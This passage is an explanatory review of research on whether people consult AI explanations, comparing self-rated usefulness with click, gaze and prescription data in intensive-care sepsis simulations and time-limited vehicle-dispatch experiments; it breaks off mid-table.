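# Do people use an AI agent's explanations under time pressure? Stated usefulness and actual use

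## What counts as using an explanation, and how it is measured

Many AI systems that advise people add an explanation to their recommendations, meaning information about why the system recommends or does something. It might be a sentence of prose or a ranked list of the data that most influenced the recommendation. Explainable AI (XAI) is the research field that builds and tests such explanations. The safety argument for them is roughly that someone who can see the reasons behind a piece of advice can notice when those reasons are bad and reject the advice. That only works if people look at the explanation, and people in cockpits, intensive care units and control rooms often have very little time to do so.

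An operator supervising several uninhabited vehicles from one screen might have ten seconds to accept or reject an AI agent's recommendation to divert one of them. A "why" button opens a hundred-word explanation, which would take about 25 seconds to read at a typical adult speed of around 240 words a minute. The operator might open the explanation and skim it, or leave the button alone and glance at the map. On a questionnaire after the session, the operator might then rate the explanations' usefulness as 6 out of 7.

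That 6 is the *stated usefulness* of the explanations, meaning how useful people say they are or were. *Actual use* is what behaviour shows, and here the word "use" can cover at least five steps. The system makes the explanation available. The operator opens it. The operator reads it. It changes the decision. The change makes the decision better. (*Consulting* an explanation means opening, looking at or reading it, whether or not it changes anything.)

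A hypothetical example shows how much the counts at each step can differ. The operator makes 100 decisions in a week and can open an explanation for each one with a single click.

| Step | Decisions (invented) |
|---|---|
| Explanation available | 100 |
| Opened | 40 |
| Read | 25 |
| Changed the decision | 10 |
| Changed it for the better | 6 |

Depending on the measure, a report on this one week could say that the operator "used" explanations 100, 40, 25, 10 or 6 per cent of the time. Even the 6 per cent figure overstates the benefit, because the other four changes made decisions worse. Suppose the agent was wrong in 20 of the 100 cases, and that without explanations the operator would have accepted 15 of those bad recommendations and all 80 good ones, making 85 right decisions. The explanations turn ten acceptances into rejections. Six are *correct rejections*, meaning refusals of wrong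 advice, and four are rejections of good advice, so the number of right decisions rises from 85 to 87. A report that counted only accepted bad advice would make the explanations look more effective, because it would show a fall from 15 cases to 9.

The steps do not always come in order, either. Gönül, Önkal and Lawrence (2006), in *The effects of structural characteristics of explanations on use of a DSS*, distinguish explanations that people call up themselves from automatic ones, which are always on display, and from ones that appear when the system's rules detect a need. People do not have to open an automatic explanation. They can also change their minds without reading an explanation, if its presence alone makes the advice look respectable. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) reports that its participants often did not read the explanations in detail, and compares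 this to people noticing that a chatbot has cited a source but not checking what the source says.

*Toward Personalized XAI* (Conati, Barral and colleagues, 2019) measured most of these steps with real people, who used a tutoring program that gives students hints while they learn an algorithm. The program was an older, rule-based kind of AI, and the hints had no time limit. Students could press a button to see up to six pages on why and how the program had picked a hint. Thirty students received hints and had the button, and 24 of them pressed it at least once. Those 24 opened explanations for three quarters of their hints on average, or 60 per cent if the six who never did are included. An eye tracker recorded an average of 38.5 seconds of looking per hint, with a range of 0.65 to 140 seconds.

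The students who opened explanations were mostly positive about them, and they rated the hints as more helpful and more trustworthy than a control group without explanations did. They did not clearly learn more. Their test scores rose by 49 per cent of the possible gain, against 45 per cent in the control group, a difference well within chance. With 24 students against 17, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit. The comparison also left out the six students who never opened an explanation, so it compares students who chose to look at explanations with students who were not offered any.

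### What each measure catches

Ratings are quick to collect. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, list self-reports among the most common ways of evaluating explanations but warn that they can be unreliable. In their simulation, intensive care doctors' ratings did not correspond to where they had looked. Part of the problem is how the question is asked. According to *Identifying Explanation Needs* (2025), people who are asked whether they want a particular explanation tend to say yes because there seems to be no downside. Open questions avoid this but require people to imagine what they might have wanted. A questionnaire after the task at least covers something that happened, but the results depend on who fills it in. In the tutoring study, the six students who never opened an explanation did not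 get the rating form, so the average rating describes only the other 24.

A finer version asks about each decision. In a fact-checking experiment with a time limit, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) had participants rate the explanation's usefulness from 1 to 7 and indicate what they had based each decision on: the AI's verdict, its certainty, its explanation, the evidence, their own knowledge or something else. This separates rated usefulness from reported use, but it still depends on people knowing what influenced them. Having them think aloud during the task avoids relying on memory, but talking adds work and may change how they make the decision.

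Click logs record behaviour directly and take almost no effort to collect. They show whether a user opened an explanation but not whether the user read it, as with the student who spent 0.65 seconds looking at each hint. They are also weak evidence of cause. *Explanations from knowledge-based systems and cooperative problem solving* (2001) followed 41 users of a working financial-planning system, also of the older rule-based generation, and found that people who called up more explanations solved problems better. The explanations may have helped, or more diligent users may have both opened more explanations and planned better.

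Eye tracking measures reading more directly. The equipment records *fixations*, the moments when the eyes rest on one spot, and researchers add up how many fall on the explanation or how long they last. Fixations show where a person looked, but not whether they understood the explanation. Comparing formats is also difficult because a bar chart takes less time to look at than a paragraph, and Nagendran and colleagues say this may have distorted their results. They also lost some participants because the eye-tracking glasses could not reliably detect their pupils.

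Reading time is a cruder measure, because it is often just the total time for the decision, which includes hesitation as well as reading. In *Less or More* (2025), a study of explanations for recommendations on very small screens, all three ways of showing an explanation made people take longer to choose a recommendation, but only one, a structured explanation that was always visible, raised the share of recommendations people accepted. Longer decision times therefore do not necessarily mean that an explanation had more influence. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) notes that neither completion time nor the rate at which people agree with the system measures performance. For example, someone who always agrees with a system that is right 80 per cent of the time has an agreement rate of 100 per cent but is right only 80 per cent of the time.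 Time is even less informative under a tight deadline of, say, ten seconds, since everyone may use all of it whether or not they read the explanation.

An experimenter can give people a small budget and charge them for each explanation, or deduct money for each second they spend reading. This shows what people expect an explanation to be worth before they see it, but not how much it helped them. Some may buy explanations they don't need out of curiosity, or refuse helpful ones to save money.

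For the step at which the decision changes, researchers compare the person's answer before and after the advice. With numerical decisions, Nagendran and colleagues use a formula from earlier research on advice-taking:

influence = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

Suppose a doctor plans to give a patient 100 millilitres of fluid an hour, the AI recommends 300, and the doctor settles on 150. The influence is (150 − 100) / (300 − 100) = 0.25, meaning the doctor moved a quarter of the way toward the recommendation. A score of 0 means the doctor ignored the advice, and 1 means the doctor adopted it entirely. The measure works poorly when the advice is close to the first answer. If the AI had recommended 110 and the doctor had gone to 120, the score would be 2, and if the advice had matched the first answer, the score would be undefined.

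More importantly, the formula measures the combined effect of the advice and the explanation. Isolating the explanation's effect requires a comparison group that sees only the recommendation. The formula also requires a first answer from the operator, who hardly has time to give one in ten seconds. Gönül and colleagues used a simpler measure in a pencil-and-paper forecasting task with 116 business students: the distance between the advice and the student's final forecast. That measure does not distinguish a student persuaded by the explanation from one who would have agreed anyway.

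None of this yet shows improvement. To show it, the experimenter has to know the right answer, include some wrong advice, and count changes for the better and for the worse separately.

### Time pressure, workload and trust

*Time pressure* means a deadline, or a penalty for each second, that leaves people less time than they would choose to take. A ten-second deadline puts no pressure on an operator who would decide in six seconds, so the only way to tell whether a deadline creates pressure is to time people with no limit. Some experiments apply the limit to the explanation itself. In the fact-checking experiment, the evidence and the explanation disappeared when time ran out, and participants had to decide without them.

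*Cognitive load* is the demand a task makes on limited attention and working memory. Researchers commonly measure it with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire from the 1980s with six scales: mental demand, physical demand, temporal demand, performance, effort and frustration. People rate how hurried the task felt on the temporal demand scale, so a higher total under a deadline may partly reflect the deadline itself. The scores are also self-reported and have the usual weaknesses of ratings.

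*Over-trust* is the belief that an AI system is more reliable than it is, while *over-reliance* is the behaviour of following its advice when it is wrong. Either can occur without the other. An operator who thinks the agent is mediocre may still accept a bad recommendation because checking would take longer than ten seconds, and an operator who greatly overrates the agent may reject a bad one after happening to look at the map. Counting accepted errors therefore cannot establish over-trust, which has to be measured by asking people how reliable they think the system is and comparing their answers with its record. The older term *automation bias* combines elements of both. It describes people who accept a computer's solution as correct and then disregard contrary information or never search for it.

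Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, tend to use the term *transparency* for how much of an automated aid's reasoning and expected results its display shows. By this definition, a display can be highly transparent even if nobody reads it.

### Expert systems and the "why" button

The operator's "why" button dates back about fifty years. In the early 1970s, a group at Stanford was building MYCIN, a program that used hand-written if-then rules to advise doctors on infections. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, the group's later account, traces MYCIN's explanations to a debugging aid. Edward Shortliffe had added a command that displayed the code for the rule MYCIN was working on, and the group realised that an English version would give a doctor some justification for the program's question. Randall Davis then renamed the command WHY and added a second one,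 HOW.

*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, gives an example in which MYCIN asks a doctor whether a patient caught an infection in hospital. If the doctor types WHY, the program shows the rule behind the question. The rule is that, given what is already on record about the organism, an infection caught outside hospital would be strong evidence (0.8 on MYCIN's scale) for a particular family of bacteria. Typing WHY again shows the purpose of finding the family. Typing HOW shows the grounds for a fact already on record. For one laboratory result, the whole answer is "You said so", with the number of the question where the doctor entered it.

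*An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes* (Teach and Shortliffe, 1981) reports a survey in which 146 physicians rated 15 possible demands on a consultation program from −2 to +2. The ability to explain its decisions scored highest, at 1.42, while never making an incorrect diagnosis scored −0.45. The survey measured only stated usefulness, not actual use, and nearly half of the physicians had no experience with computers. By 1990, almost all commercial software for building expert systems had adopted MYCIN's type of explanation, according to Tong in *An Explanation Facility for a Grammar Writing System*.

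Tests with users came more slowly. In *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice*, Ye and Johnson (1995) had 20 practising auditors evaluate a system's output. Explanations made the advice more acceptable to the auditors, especially explanations that justified a conclusion instead of retracing the rules, but acceptable advice may still be wrong. In *The Use and Effects of Knowledge-based System Explanations*, Dhaliwal and Benbasat (1996) proposed studying the use of explanations separately from their effects on learning, perceptions of the system and decisions. This division is similar to the five steps.

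Gregor and Benbasat (1999) reviewed this work in *Explanations from Intelligent Systems*, published in *MIS Quarterly*. They concluded that explanations matter to people when something in the system's output looks anomalous, when they want to learn, and when they lack a specific piece of knowledge that the task requires. Even then, people will not use an explanation that takes "too much" effort to get, so Gregor and Benbasat advised designers to fit explanations to the case at hand and to show them automatically where this is unobtrusive, or else put them behind a link.

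Most of their evidence came from rule-based systems, but the argument also applies to the operator with ten seconds. Clicking the button is easy, but the operator doesn't have the 25 seconds needed to read the explanation. A wrong recommendation that looks normal also gives the operator no reason to click.

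## Intensive care doctors: ratings compared with prescriptions and gaze

In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. To keep the blood circulating, intensive care doctors give fluid through a drip and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. Badly wrong doses of either can be fatal, but nobody knows the best dose for a particular patient, and doctors given identical information prescribe very different amounts. Software could therefore help doctors choose a dose, but for the same reason, researchers usually can't say whether a doctor was right to follow it.

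Researchers at Imperial College London built a system called the AI Clinician to recommend both doses. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues described it in 2018 in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. It is older than today's language models and was trained by *reinforcement learning*, in which software learns from experience which actions lead to the best eventual outcomes. It learned from the records of 17,083 patients in Boston hospitals. The system divides each stay into four-hour blocks, assigns the patient in each block to one of 750 groups of similar cases, and recommends the doses it estimates will turn out best for that group. In a separate set of records, Komorowski and colleagues found that mortality was lowest where the doctors' actual doses had matched the system's. This doesn't prove the doses saved anyone, since the doctors' doses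 may match the system's most often for the patients who are easiest to treat.

Staff who might work with such a system say they want it to give reasons. Micocci, Kettley-Linsell and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Integration of AI in Sepsis Management*, interviewed a handful of doctors and nurses at three London hospitals about the AI Clinician and showed some of them its advice on one patient. The staff said they would need a clear rationale. One senior nurse couldn't understand why the system kept recommending a small dose of vasopressor after the patient's blood pressure had reached its target. Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, heard similar views in 2024 when they interviewed 14 intensive care doctors and nurses in Australia about software that warns of deteriorating patients. But half wanted explanations to be short and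 optional, and six trusted accurate predictions more than accurate explanations.

People in interviews like these are guessing what they would find useful. Three papers from Imperial, which report two experiments in total, compare what doctors said about explanations with what they did.

### Prescribing with and without an explanation

Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, asked 86 intensive care doctors with a median of 11 years' clinical experience to prescribe for patients in a simulation. Each worked through 16 cases from real records, the first four as practice, and chose a dose of fluid and a dose of vasopressor for the next hour. A screen laid out much like British hospital software showed the patient's data, either alone or with one of three additions: the doses other doctors had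 given similar patients, the AI Clinician's doses, or the AI Clinician's doses with an explanation. Each doctor saw all four versions, on different patients. Different doctors saw the same patient in different versions, so the researchers could compare prescriptions for that patient with and without each kind of help.

| Shown besides the patient's data | Change in fluid (ml per hour) | Change in vasopressor (mcg per kg per minute) | Time per patient (seconds) |
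|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | – | 83 |
| Other doctors' doses | 70 | 0.04 | 83 |
| AI's doses | 90 | 0.05 | 79 |
| AI's doses and explanation | 85 | 0.05 | 83 |

The changes are average distances from what doctors prescribed for the same patient with nothing extra on the screen, counting increases and decreases alike. Showing the AI's doses made a statistically significant difference to prescriptions of both drugs. The fluid result looks sturdier, because a conference abstract on the same experiment, *Impact of XAI dose suggestions on the prescriptions of ICU doctors* (Nagendran, Gordon and Faisal, 2022), reported an effect on fluid but none on vasopressor. Showing other doctors' doses had no statistically significant effect on either drug. That doesn't show that doctors trust software more than their peers, since the peers' doses were genuine and often differed from the AI's.

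Comparing the last two rows shows that the explanation added nothing to the effect of the bare numbers. Doctors who saw the explanation changed their prescriptions by 5 ml per hour less than doctors who saw only the numbers, and the vasopressor figures are the same.

The completion times don't differ significantly, but this is weak evidence that doctors skipped the explanation, which was a list of five items. At the reading speed of 240 words a minute used earlier, the four-second gap between the AI's doses alone and the doses with an explanation is enough to read 16 words, which would cover most of such a list. Doctors could also have read the explanation and spent correspondingly less time on the charts.

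The AI Clinician puts a patient into one of its 750 groups by comparing more than 40 measurements with the average for each group. The explanation listed the five measurements on which the patient came closest to the group's average, starting with the closest. (Researchers call this kind of ranking *feature importance*.) The list gave the doctor some idea of why the system had put the patient in that group, but not of why patients in the group should get 300 ml an hour instead of 100. Doctors therefore had little basis for judging the dose, whereas a radiologist can at least check a highlighted patch against the X-ray.

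Several participants complained that the measurements on the list made no physiological sense as reasons for the dose, so at least those doctors had read the explanation and weren't persuaded by it. It's also possible that the doctors had already moved as far as they were willing to based on the numbers alone, in which case even a better explanation would have had no further effect. The experiment can't distinguish between these possibilities. Its result applies to one simple and rather odd kind of explanation, and is little evidence of what a good one would do.

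### Low ratings that still failed to predict behaviour

After the last case, the doctors rated the usefulness of the explanations from 1 to 5. The average was 2.22 among doctors still in training and 1.97 among consultants. Both groups gave slightly higher ratings to the idea of showing the AI's doses and other doctors' doses together, averaging 2.98 among doctors in training and 2.39 among consultants.

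As a group, the doctors said the explanations were not much use, and their prescriptions were consistent with that. The mismatch appears among individual doctors. If ratings reflected use, the doctors who rated the explanation 4 or 5 should have behaved differently from those who rated it 1. Nagendran and colleagues measured how far each doctor's prescriptions fell from the AI's doses in the cases with an explanation, and found no correlation with the ratings for either drug. They conclude that self-reports are a doubtful way to evaluate explanations for clinical experts.

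Agreement with the AI is a poor sign of whether a doctor used the explanation, so this test is weaker than it sounds, though the conclusion may well be right. Suppose two doctors both rate an explanation 5. One sees that the five measurements listed fit the patient and takes the AI's dose. The other notices that the list leaves out the patient's failing heart and prescribes half as much fluid. Both have used the explanation as its designers hoped, but their agreement scores are at opposite ends of the scale. Across many such doctors, the correlation between rating and agreement would be around zero even if every rating were accurate. To tell whether the ratings were accurate, the researchers would have needed to know which of the AI's doses were bad, and for sepsis there is no set of known correct doses to check against.

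Doctors also use advice in ways that a measure of agreement doesn't capture. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) watched 24 intensive care clinicians work with another sepsis system. Explanations generally raised their confidence in the AI, but the clinicians often followed one part of a recommendation and rejected or postponed another.

A much larger experiment shows that using advice selectively in this way can lead to better decisions than always following it. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, gave 228 American critical care doctors difficult cases in late 2025, after five specialists had scored every treatment option. The experiment compared ways of presenting advice and did not test explanations as such. Doctors who received a single recommended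 treatment chose a top-scoring option in 56.3 per cent of decisions, compared with the 31.8 per cent they would have reached by always following the recommendation. Doctors with no AI chose a top-scoring option 47.1 per cent of the time, but their difference from the doctors who received a recommendation could be due to chance. When the advice was poor, doctors often chose a neighbouring plan, such as the recommended amount of fluid with a different vasopressor decision, and these plans were right far more often than plans further from the recommendation. Counting only how often doctors followed the advice would record many of these decisions as failures to use the AI.

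Before the Imperial experiment, the doctors also answered four questions about their attitude to AI. Enthusiasts prescribed doses barely closer to the AI's than sceptics did. The correlations were about −0.08 for both drugs, so attitude accounted for less than one per cent of the variation. Enthusiasm about AI in general is not the same as over-trust in this system, but if general faith in AI were what drove people to follow it, some sign of that should have appeared here.

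### Where the doctors looked

The second experiment addressed the biggest gaps in the first by giving doctors deliberately good or bad AI advice, asking for their own doses before showing them the AI's, and recording their eye movements. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) describes the decisions of all 38 doctors who took part. The 2024 eye-tracking paper by Nagendran and colleagues, the source of the measures in the previous section, covers the 19 whose eyes the equipment could follow. Because both papers report the same experiment, they don't independently confirm each other.

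Each doctor saw six patients in a simulated intensive care room, with a mannequin, a working vital signs monitor, a paper chart and a nurse played by one of the researchers. After examining each patient, the doctor told the nurse what doses to give for the next hour. A 60-inch screen beside the bed then showed the AI's recommendation, and the doctor could keep or change the doses. There was no real AI. The researchers had invented the recommendations, four safe and two unsafe for each doctor, but told the doctors that the system had done well on past records. The unsafe ones were extreme overdoses or underdoses, such as a dramatic increase in vasopressor for a patient with leaky, infected heart valves and high blood pressure.

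Four explanations appeared together around the recommendation, without anyone having to click. The first described in words how much better the recommended dose had scored than the alternatives. The second gave the predicted change in the patient's short-term risk of death. The third ranked the five most important pieces of patient data, and the fourth described the three past cases that had most influenced the system.

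The eye tracker recorded an average of 704 fixations on the AI screen when the advice was safe and 962 when it was unsafe, a 37 per cent increase that is unlikely to be due to chance. The doctors evidently noticed that something was wrong, but the eye tracking did not clearly show that they turned to the explanations to find out what. Fixations on each explanation averaged 75 with safe advice and 94 with unsafe advice, a difference that was not statistically significant. Nagendran and colleagues say that almost all the extra fixations were on the recommendation itself.

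That last statement seems a bit strong for the numbers. Four explanations at an average of 75 fixations each make 300, and four at 94 make 376, so the explanations would account for 76 of the 258 extra fixations, or roughly 30 per cent. Their share of all fixations on the screen fell slightly, from about 43 to 39 per cent. The researchers calculated that 19 doctors were too few to detect a difference of this size reliably. The doctors showed no clear increase in attention to the explanations when the advice was dangerous, but a modest increase remains quite possible.

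The doctors did not ignore the explanations. They looked at them between 3.3 and 6.1 times as much as chance would predict, allowing for the area each one took up in their field of view. But their blinking, an indirect measure of concentration, suggests that they paid less attention to the AI material than to the clinical information. People tend to blink less when they are concentrating, and these doctors blinked about 24 times a minute while looking at the AI screen and its parts, compared with 12 times a minute while looking at the patient, the monitor and the chart.

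Another problem with treating the explanations as a failed safety check is that each patient's four explanations were the same whether the recommended dose was safe or unsafe. A doctor who looked harder at them would not have found the fault there. The researchers chose this design because varying the quality of the explanations would have needed many more groups of doctors. Doctors had no way of knowing that the explanations would not help, so the gaze data can still show whether they looked for reasons when a dose seemed wrong, but not whether they could have learned something from a more informative explanation.

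The ratings were higher this time, averaging 3.2 on a scale from 0 to 4. That is 80 per cent of the way up the scale, compared with 24 to 30 per cent for the averages in the first experiment. The doctors, the setting and the explanations all differed, so we can't tell which of these raised the score. Doctors who rated an explanation as more useful did not look at it more, and this was true for all four explanations. However, a study of 19 people could easily have missed a moderate correlation.

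The doctors rated the description of past cases 1.4 out of 4, far below their rating for the explanations in general, yet they looked at it more, relative to its size, than at any other explanation. They looked at the ranked list of patient data the least. Some of this difference must be because text takes longer to read. A doctor may also look at something for a long time because it is confusing, and then rate it as useless. If so, the rating and the gaze data are both accurate, but neither should be treated as a measure of the other.

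### How the doctors caught the unsafe advice

The doctors were rather good at spotting unsafe recommendations. In each case, Festor and colleagues asked them whether they would stop the AI's doses if a machine were about to give them automatically. They would have stopped 83 per cent of the unsafe recommendations, or about 63 out of 76. The figure of 92 per cent in the paper's abstract also includes cases where the doctor would have let the dose through but asked for a senior opinion. In about six cases, the doctor would have neither stopped the unsafe dose nor asked for a senior opinion.

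The doctors also would have stopped 29 per cent of the safe recommendations. Some of that is ordinary disagreement in a field without agreed answers, but it suggests that they didn't accept the AI's advice uncritically. Nagendran and colleagues cite an earlier study of 50 general practitioners in which only 10 per cent disagreed with wrong AI advice about a skin problem. The intensive care doctors had an advantage over those GPs because they were specialists in the task and the errors were huge. They would presumably have missed subtler errors more often.

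The experiment can't directly show how much the explanations contributed to the 83 per cent, because every doctor saw explanations every time. If the explanations had helped much, doctors who saw a strange dose would probably have turned to the explanation for it, but the eye-tracking data show no clear sign of that. The doctors also didn't go back to the chart or the monitor noticeably more after unsafe advice, as they might have done to work out what the AI had got wrong.

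Committing to a dose beforehand may be a simpler reason for most of the doctors' protection against bad recommendations. Each doctor had examined the patient and named a dose aloud before seeing the AI's recommendation. Someone who has just decided on a small dose of vasopressor doesn't need an explanation to see that an enormous recommended dose conflicts with it.

Doctors who rejected the AI's advice could still be influenced by it. The doctors changed at least one dose in 105 of the 228 cases (46 per cent) after seeing the AI's recommendation. The average change in fluid was 80 ml per hour after safe advice and 40 ml per hour after unsafe advice, while the average change in vasopressor was 0.01 mcg per kg per minute after safe advice and 0.08 after unsafe advice. The vasopressor change was larger after unsafe advice partly because some unsafe recommendations were so far from normal practice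 that even a small step towards them was a large change in dose. There is little reason to attribute these changes to the explanations, since explanations had no measurable additional effect in the first experiment, which, unlike this one, included cases without them.

When they were unsure, the doctors turned to other people. They wanted a senior or second opinion in 40 per cent of cases before seeing any advice, 57 per cent after unsafe advice and 36 per cent after safe advice. Doctors with less than five years in intensive care asked in 70 per cent of cases, and more experienced ones in 28 per cent. The doctors who moved furthest towards an unsafe dose also tended to ask for help, so a colleague would have had a chance to catch many of the worst changes. Bad advice had a much clearer effect on these requests than on how the doctors looked at the explanations, although the data on requests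 come from twice as many doctors. The eye-tracked half also included a smaller proportion of senior doctors, 32 per cent against 55 per cent in the whole group.

The London interviews are consistent with this. Doctors told Micocci and colleagues that they would be comfortable with the AI when it agreed with them and would otherwise check with a colleague. That makes sense, because a colleague can answer follow-up questions and consider information about the patient that the software never received.

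In one of each doctor's two unsafe cases, the nurse followed a script and tried up to three times to change the doctor's mind about whether to stop the AI's dose. Of the 38 doctors, 36 kept their decision. The other two, both junior, switched from stopping a dangerous dose to accepting it. Two doctors are too few to estimate how often this would happen on a ward.

### Unhurried decisions in an urgent field

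None of these doctors worked against a deadline. Festor and colleagues state that there was "no time pressure". They allowed about seven minutes per patient, based on practice runs, and let the doctors work at their own pace. The 19 with eye-tracking data took 5.4 minutes on average. The 2023 paper mentions no time limit, and 16 cases at about 80 seconds each would have taken only about half of the 45-minute session. These experiments show a gap between ratings and behaviour in a field known for urgency, but they can't show an effect of time pressure.

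The doctors had time to read the explanations, which were already on the screen, but their ratings still did not predict what they looked at or prescribed. This mismatch can therefore occur without a deadline, though a deadline may add to it.

Cognitive load remains largely untested in this setting. Festor and colleagues looked for signs of it in the eye-tracking data and found no significant relation to their own ratings of each case's difficulty. They didn't give the doctors a workload questionnaire, and they acknowledge that a simulation suite can't reproduce the competing demands of a real ward, where a doctor may have other patients getting worse. The decision was also slow compared with those in a cockpit or a control room. Intensive care doctors normally set a target, such as a blood pressure, and leave the nurse to adjust the doses until the patient reaches it. The doses in these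 experiments covered the next hour of treatment, which is a long time compared with the ten seconds available to the operator with the "why" button.

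## Controllers of uninhabited vehicles: short deadlines and explanations on request

In a series of experiments at the University of Western Australia, students did a job similar to that of the operator with the "why" button. An automated adviser called the Recommender proposed sending one of two uninhabited vehicles on a mission. Unlike the intensive care doctors, the students had only seconds to accept or reject the proposal. The Recommender is a simulated aid whose mistakes the researchers plan in advance, so every mission, unlike a sepsis dose, has a known right answer.

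Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, used a typical version of the task with 131 undergraduates, who each completed 200 missions. A mission goes like this:

1. A map shows two vehicles and the route each would take to a search area.
2. Each vehicle has three scores: how long it will take, how easily others could discover it, and how much fuel it will use. Lower is better.
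3. Percentages show how much each score matters. If one counts for 80 per cent, the student can ignore the other two. If two count for 45 per cent each, the mission is harder.
4. Four symbols mark conditions such as rain. Between one and three of them lie on a vehicle's route and change its scores. The rest are irrelevant.
5. The Recommender names its preferred vehicle as Plan A and the other as Plan B.
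6. The student picks a plan within 25 seconds, or the mission counts as a mistake. The screen then shows whether the Recommender and the student were right.

The Recommender was right on 75 per cent of missions. On half of the missions, students used a low-transparency display, which showed little more than that the Recommender had read the percentages correctly. On the other half, they used a high-transparency display, which also showed which vehicle the Recommender rated higher on each score. This display included bar graphs of the Recommender's calculations, with a symbol above the bar for each condition it had used.

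In an invented example, time counts for 80 per cent, Vehicle 1 needs 30 minutes and Vehicle 2 needs 35, but rain on Vehicle 1's route will add 10 minutes, so Vehicle 2 is the right choice. If the Recommender misses the rain, it will propose Vehicle 1, and the fuller display will show a 30-minute bar with no rain symbol above it. A student who compares the bar with the map can see what went wrong. The explanations in the intensive care simulation didn't reveal errors in this way. Students still can't reject the advice whenever they spot an error, because the researchers added an error too small to change the answer on a tenth of the missions with good advice.

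### Agreeing more and discriminating better

Students who accept more of the Recommender's proposals might have become better at recognising good advice, or they might just be agreeing more often. Researchers separate the two with a pair of measures from signal detection theory. *Sensitivity*, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is how well people tell good advice from bad. *Bias*, written c, is how strongly they lean towards accepting or rejecting advice of either kind. Both are calculated from the hit rate, which is the share of good advice people accept, and the correct rejection rate, which is the share of bad advice they reject:

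d′ = z(hit rate) + z(correct rejection rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) − z(correct rejection rate)]

Here z converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so 50 per cent becomes 0 and 84 per cent becomes about 1. A d′ of 0 means people accept bad advice as often as good advice. A negative c means they lean towards accepting advice.

The first two rows of the table use the average rates of the 64 students in the 2024 experiment who saw only the Recommender's proposals and one of the two displays. The last row is hypothetical and shows what would have happened if the fuller display had raised the hit rate by the same amount, but only by making students more inclined to agree.

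| Display | Hit rate | Correct rejection rate | d′ | c | Right decisions per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low transparency | 85% | 72% | 1.62 | −0.23 | 82 |
| High transparency | 91% | 73% | 1.95 | −0.36 | 87 |
| More agreement only (hypothetical) | 91% | 61% | 1.62 | −0.53 | 84 |

For the first row, z(0.85) is 1.04 and z(0.72) is 0.58, which add up to a d′ of 1.62. (The researchers' own values of d′ are somewhat higher, at 1.79 and 2.18, because they calculated it for each student before averaging.)

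In the hypothetical row, students are no better at telling good advice from bad, but they make more right decisions because they agree more often and three quarters of the advice is good. They also accept about ten of the 25 bad proposals instead of seven. If an evaluation reported only overall accuracy, the explanation would look like a success.

The real students did better than that. The fuller display made them more inclined to agree with the Recommender, but also better at telling good advice from bad. They decided about a second faster, and rated their workload lower and their trust in the Recommender higher. But the whole improvement came from accepting good advice more often. They accepted about seven of every 25 bad proposals with either display, even though the fuller one showed the mistake. The fuller display was useful, but it didn't provide the safety benefit that people usually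 expect of explanations.

This may be because students read the Recommender's sums off the bars instead of doing their own. An earlier experiment with a simulated aid is consistent with this explanation. In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues (2023) let participants check the advice with a calculator for a fee. Those with a more transparent display checked less often, and their decisions were no more accurate.

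The 2024 experiment also included 67 students whose Recommender was labelled "somewhat" or "highly" confident on each mission. They were more suspicious when it was somewhat confident, rejecting 74 per cent of bad advice compared with 64 per cent when it was highly confident. The fuller display helped about equally at both confidence levels. It should have helped more on the "somewhat" confident missions if students had responded to the lower rating by checking the bar graphs for a mistake.

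### Cutting the limit from 25 seconds to 12

A 25-second limit doesn't put much pressure on most students. Participants in the 2024 experiment took about 14 seconds per mission while practising without advice, and 11 or 12 seconds for correct decisions once they had advice. A 12-second limit would therefore cut many decisions short.

*Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure* (Tatasciore and Loft, 2024) compared these two limits in the same task, again with a simulated aid. When people had only 12 seconds, they used the advice less accurately and reported a higher workload. The high-transparency display improved accuracy and raised ratings of trust and usability, but it did not offset the harm from the shorter deadline.

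The explanations could still have helped people in a hurry. Suppose the fuller display raised accuracy from 80 to 85 per cent with 25 seconds, and from 70 to 75 per cent with 12 (again, invented figures). It would help equally at both limits, though accuracy would still be ten points lower with the shorter deadline. Tatasciore and Loft suggest that time pressure can affect how people process a highly transparent display. They may read less of it, or they may read it and have no time left to compare it with the map. We can't tell which from accuracy scores, and the difference matters because a shorter explanation would help more in the first case.

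Another option is to explain the system before the task begins. In *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025), 72 students steered a simulated ship away from collisions, with eight seconds to act on each recommendation from an automated aid. The instructions listed the factors the aid considered, including a rule that ships should pass behind each other. The students followed the advice more often and steered more safely than people in earlier work who didn't get this explanation. However, the researchers had also changed the aid, which previously ignored the rule, so the explanation may not account for all of the improvement. A second experiment added the aid's confidence in each recommendation, which brought no benefit. In both experiments, how much people said they trusted the aid was only weakly related to how often they followed it.

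### When people could choose the explanation

In all the vehicle experiments described so far, the researchers decided which display a student saw. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, let students choose. The researchers expected people who asked for an explanation to read it more carefully and so use the advice better. The Recommender was still simulated, but this time it was right on 80 per cent of missions, and students could earn a bonus of up to 30 Australian dollars for good decisions.

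In the first experiment, 73 students began each mission with six seconds to view the conditions and percentages without the advice. They then rated the mission's difficulty, and on 50 of their 150 missions they chose between the low- and high-transparency displays. They then had up to 24 seconds to decide. The second experiment had no preview, and its 88 different students had 30 seconds in total for each mission. On the missions with a choice, they started with the low-transparency display and could click for the high-transparency one at any time.

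| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
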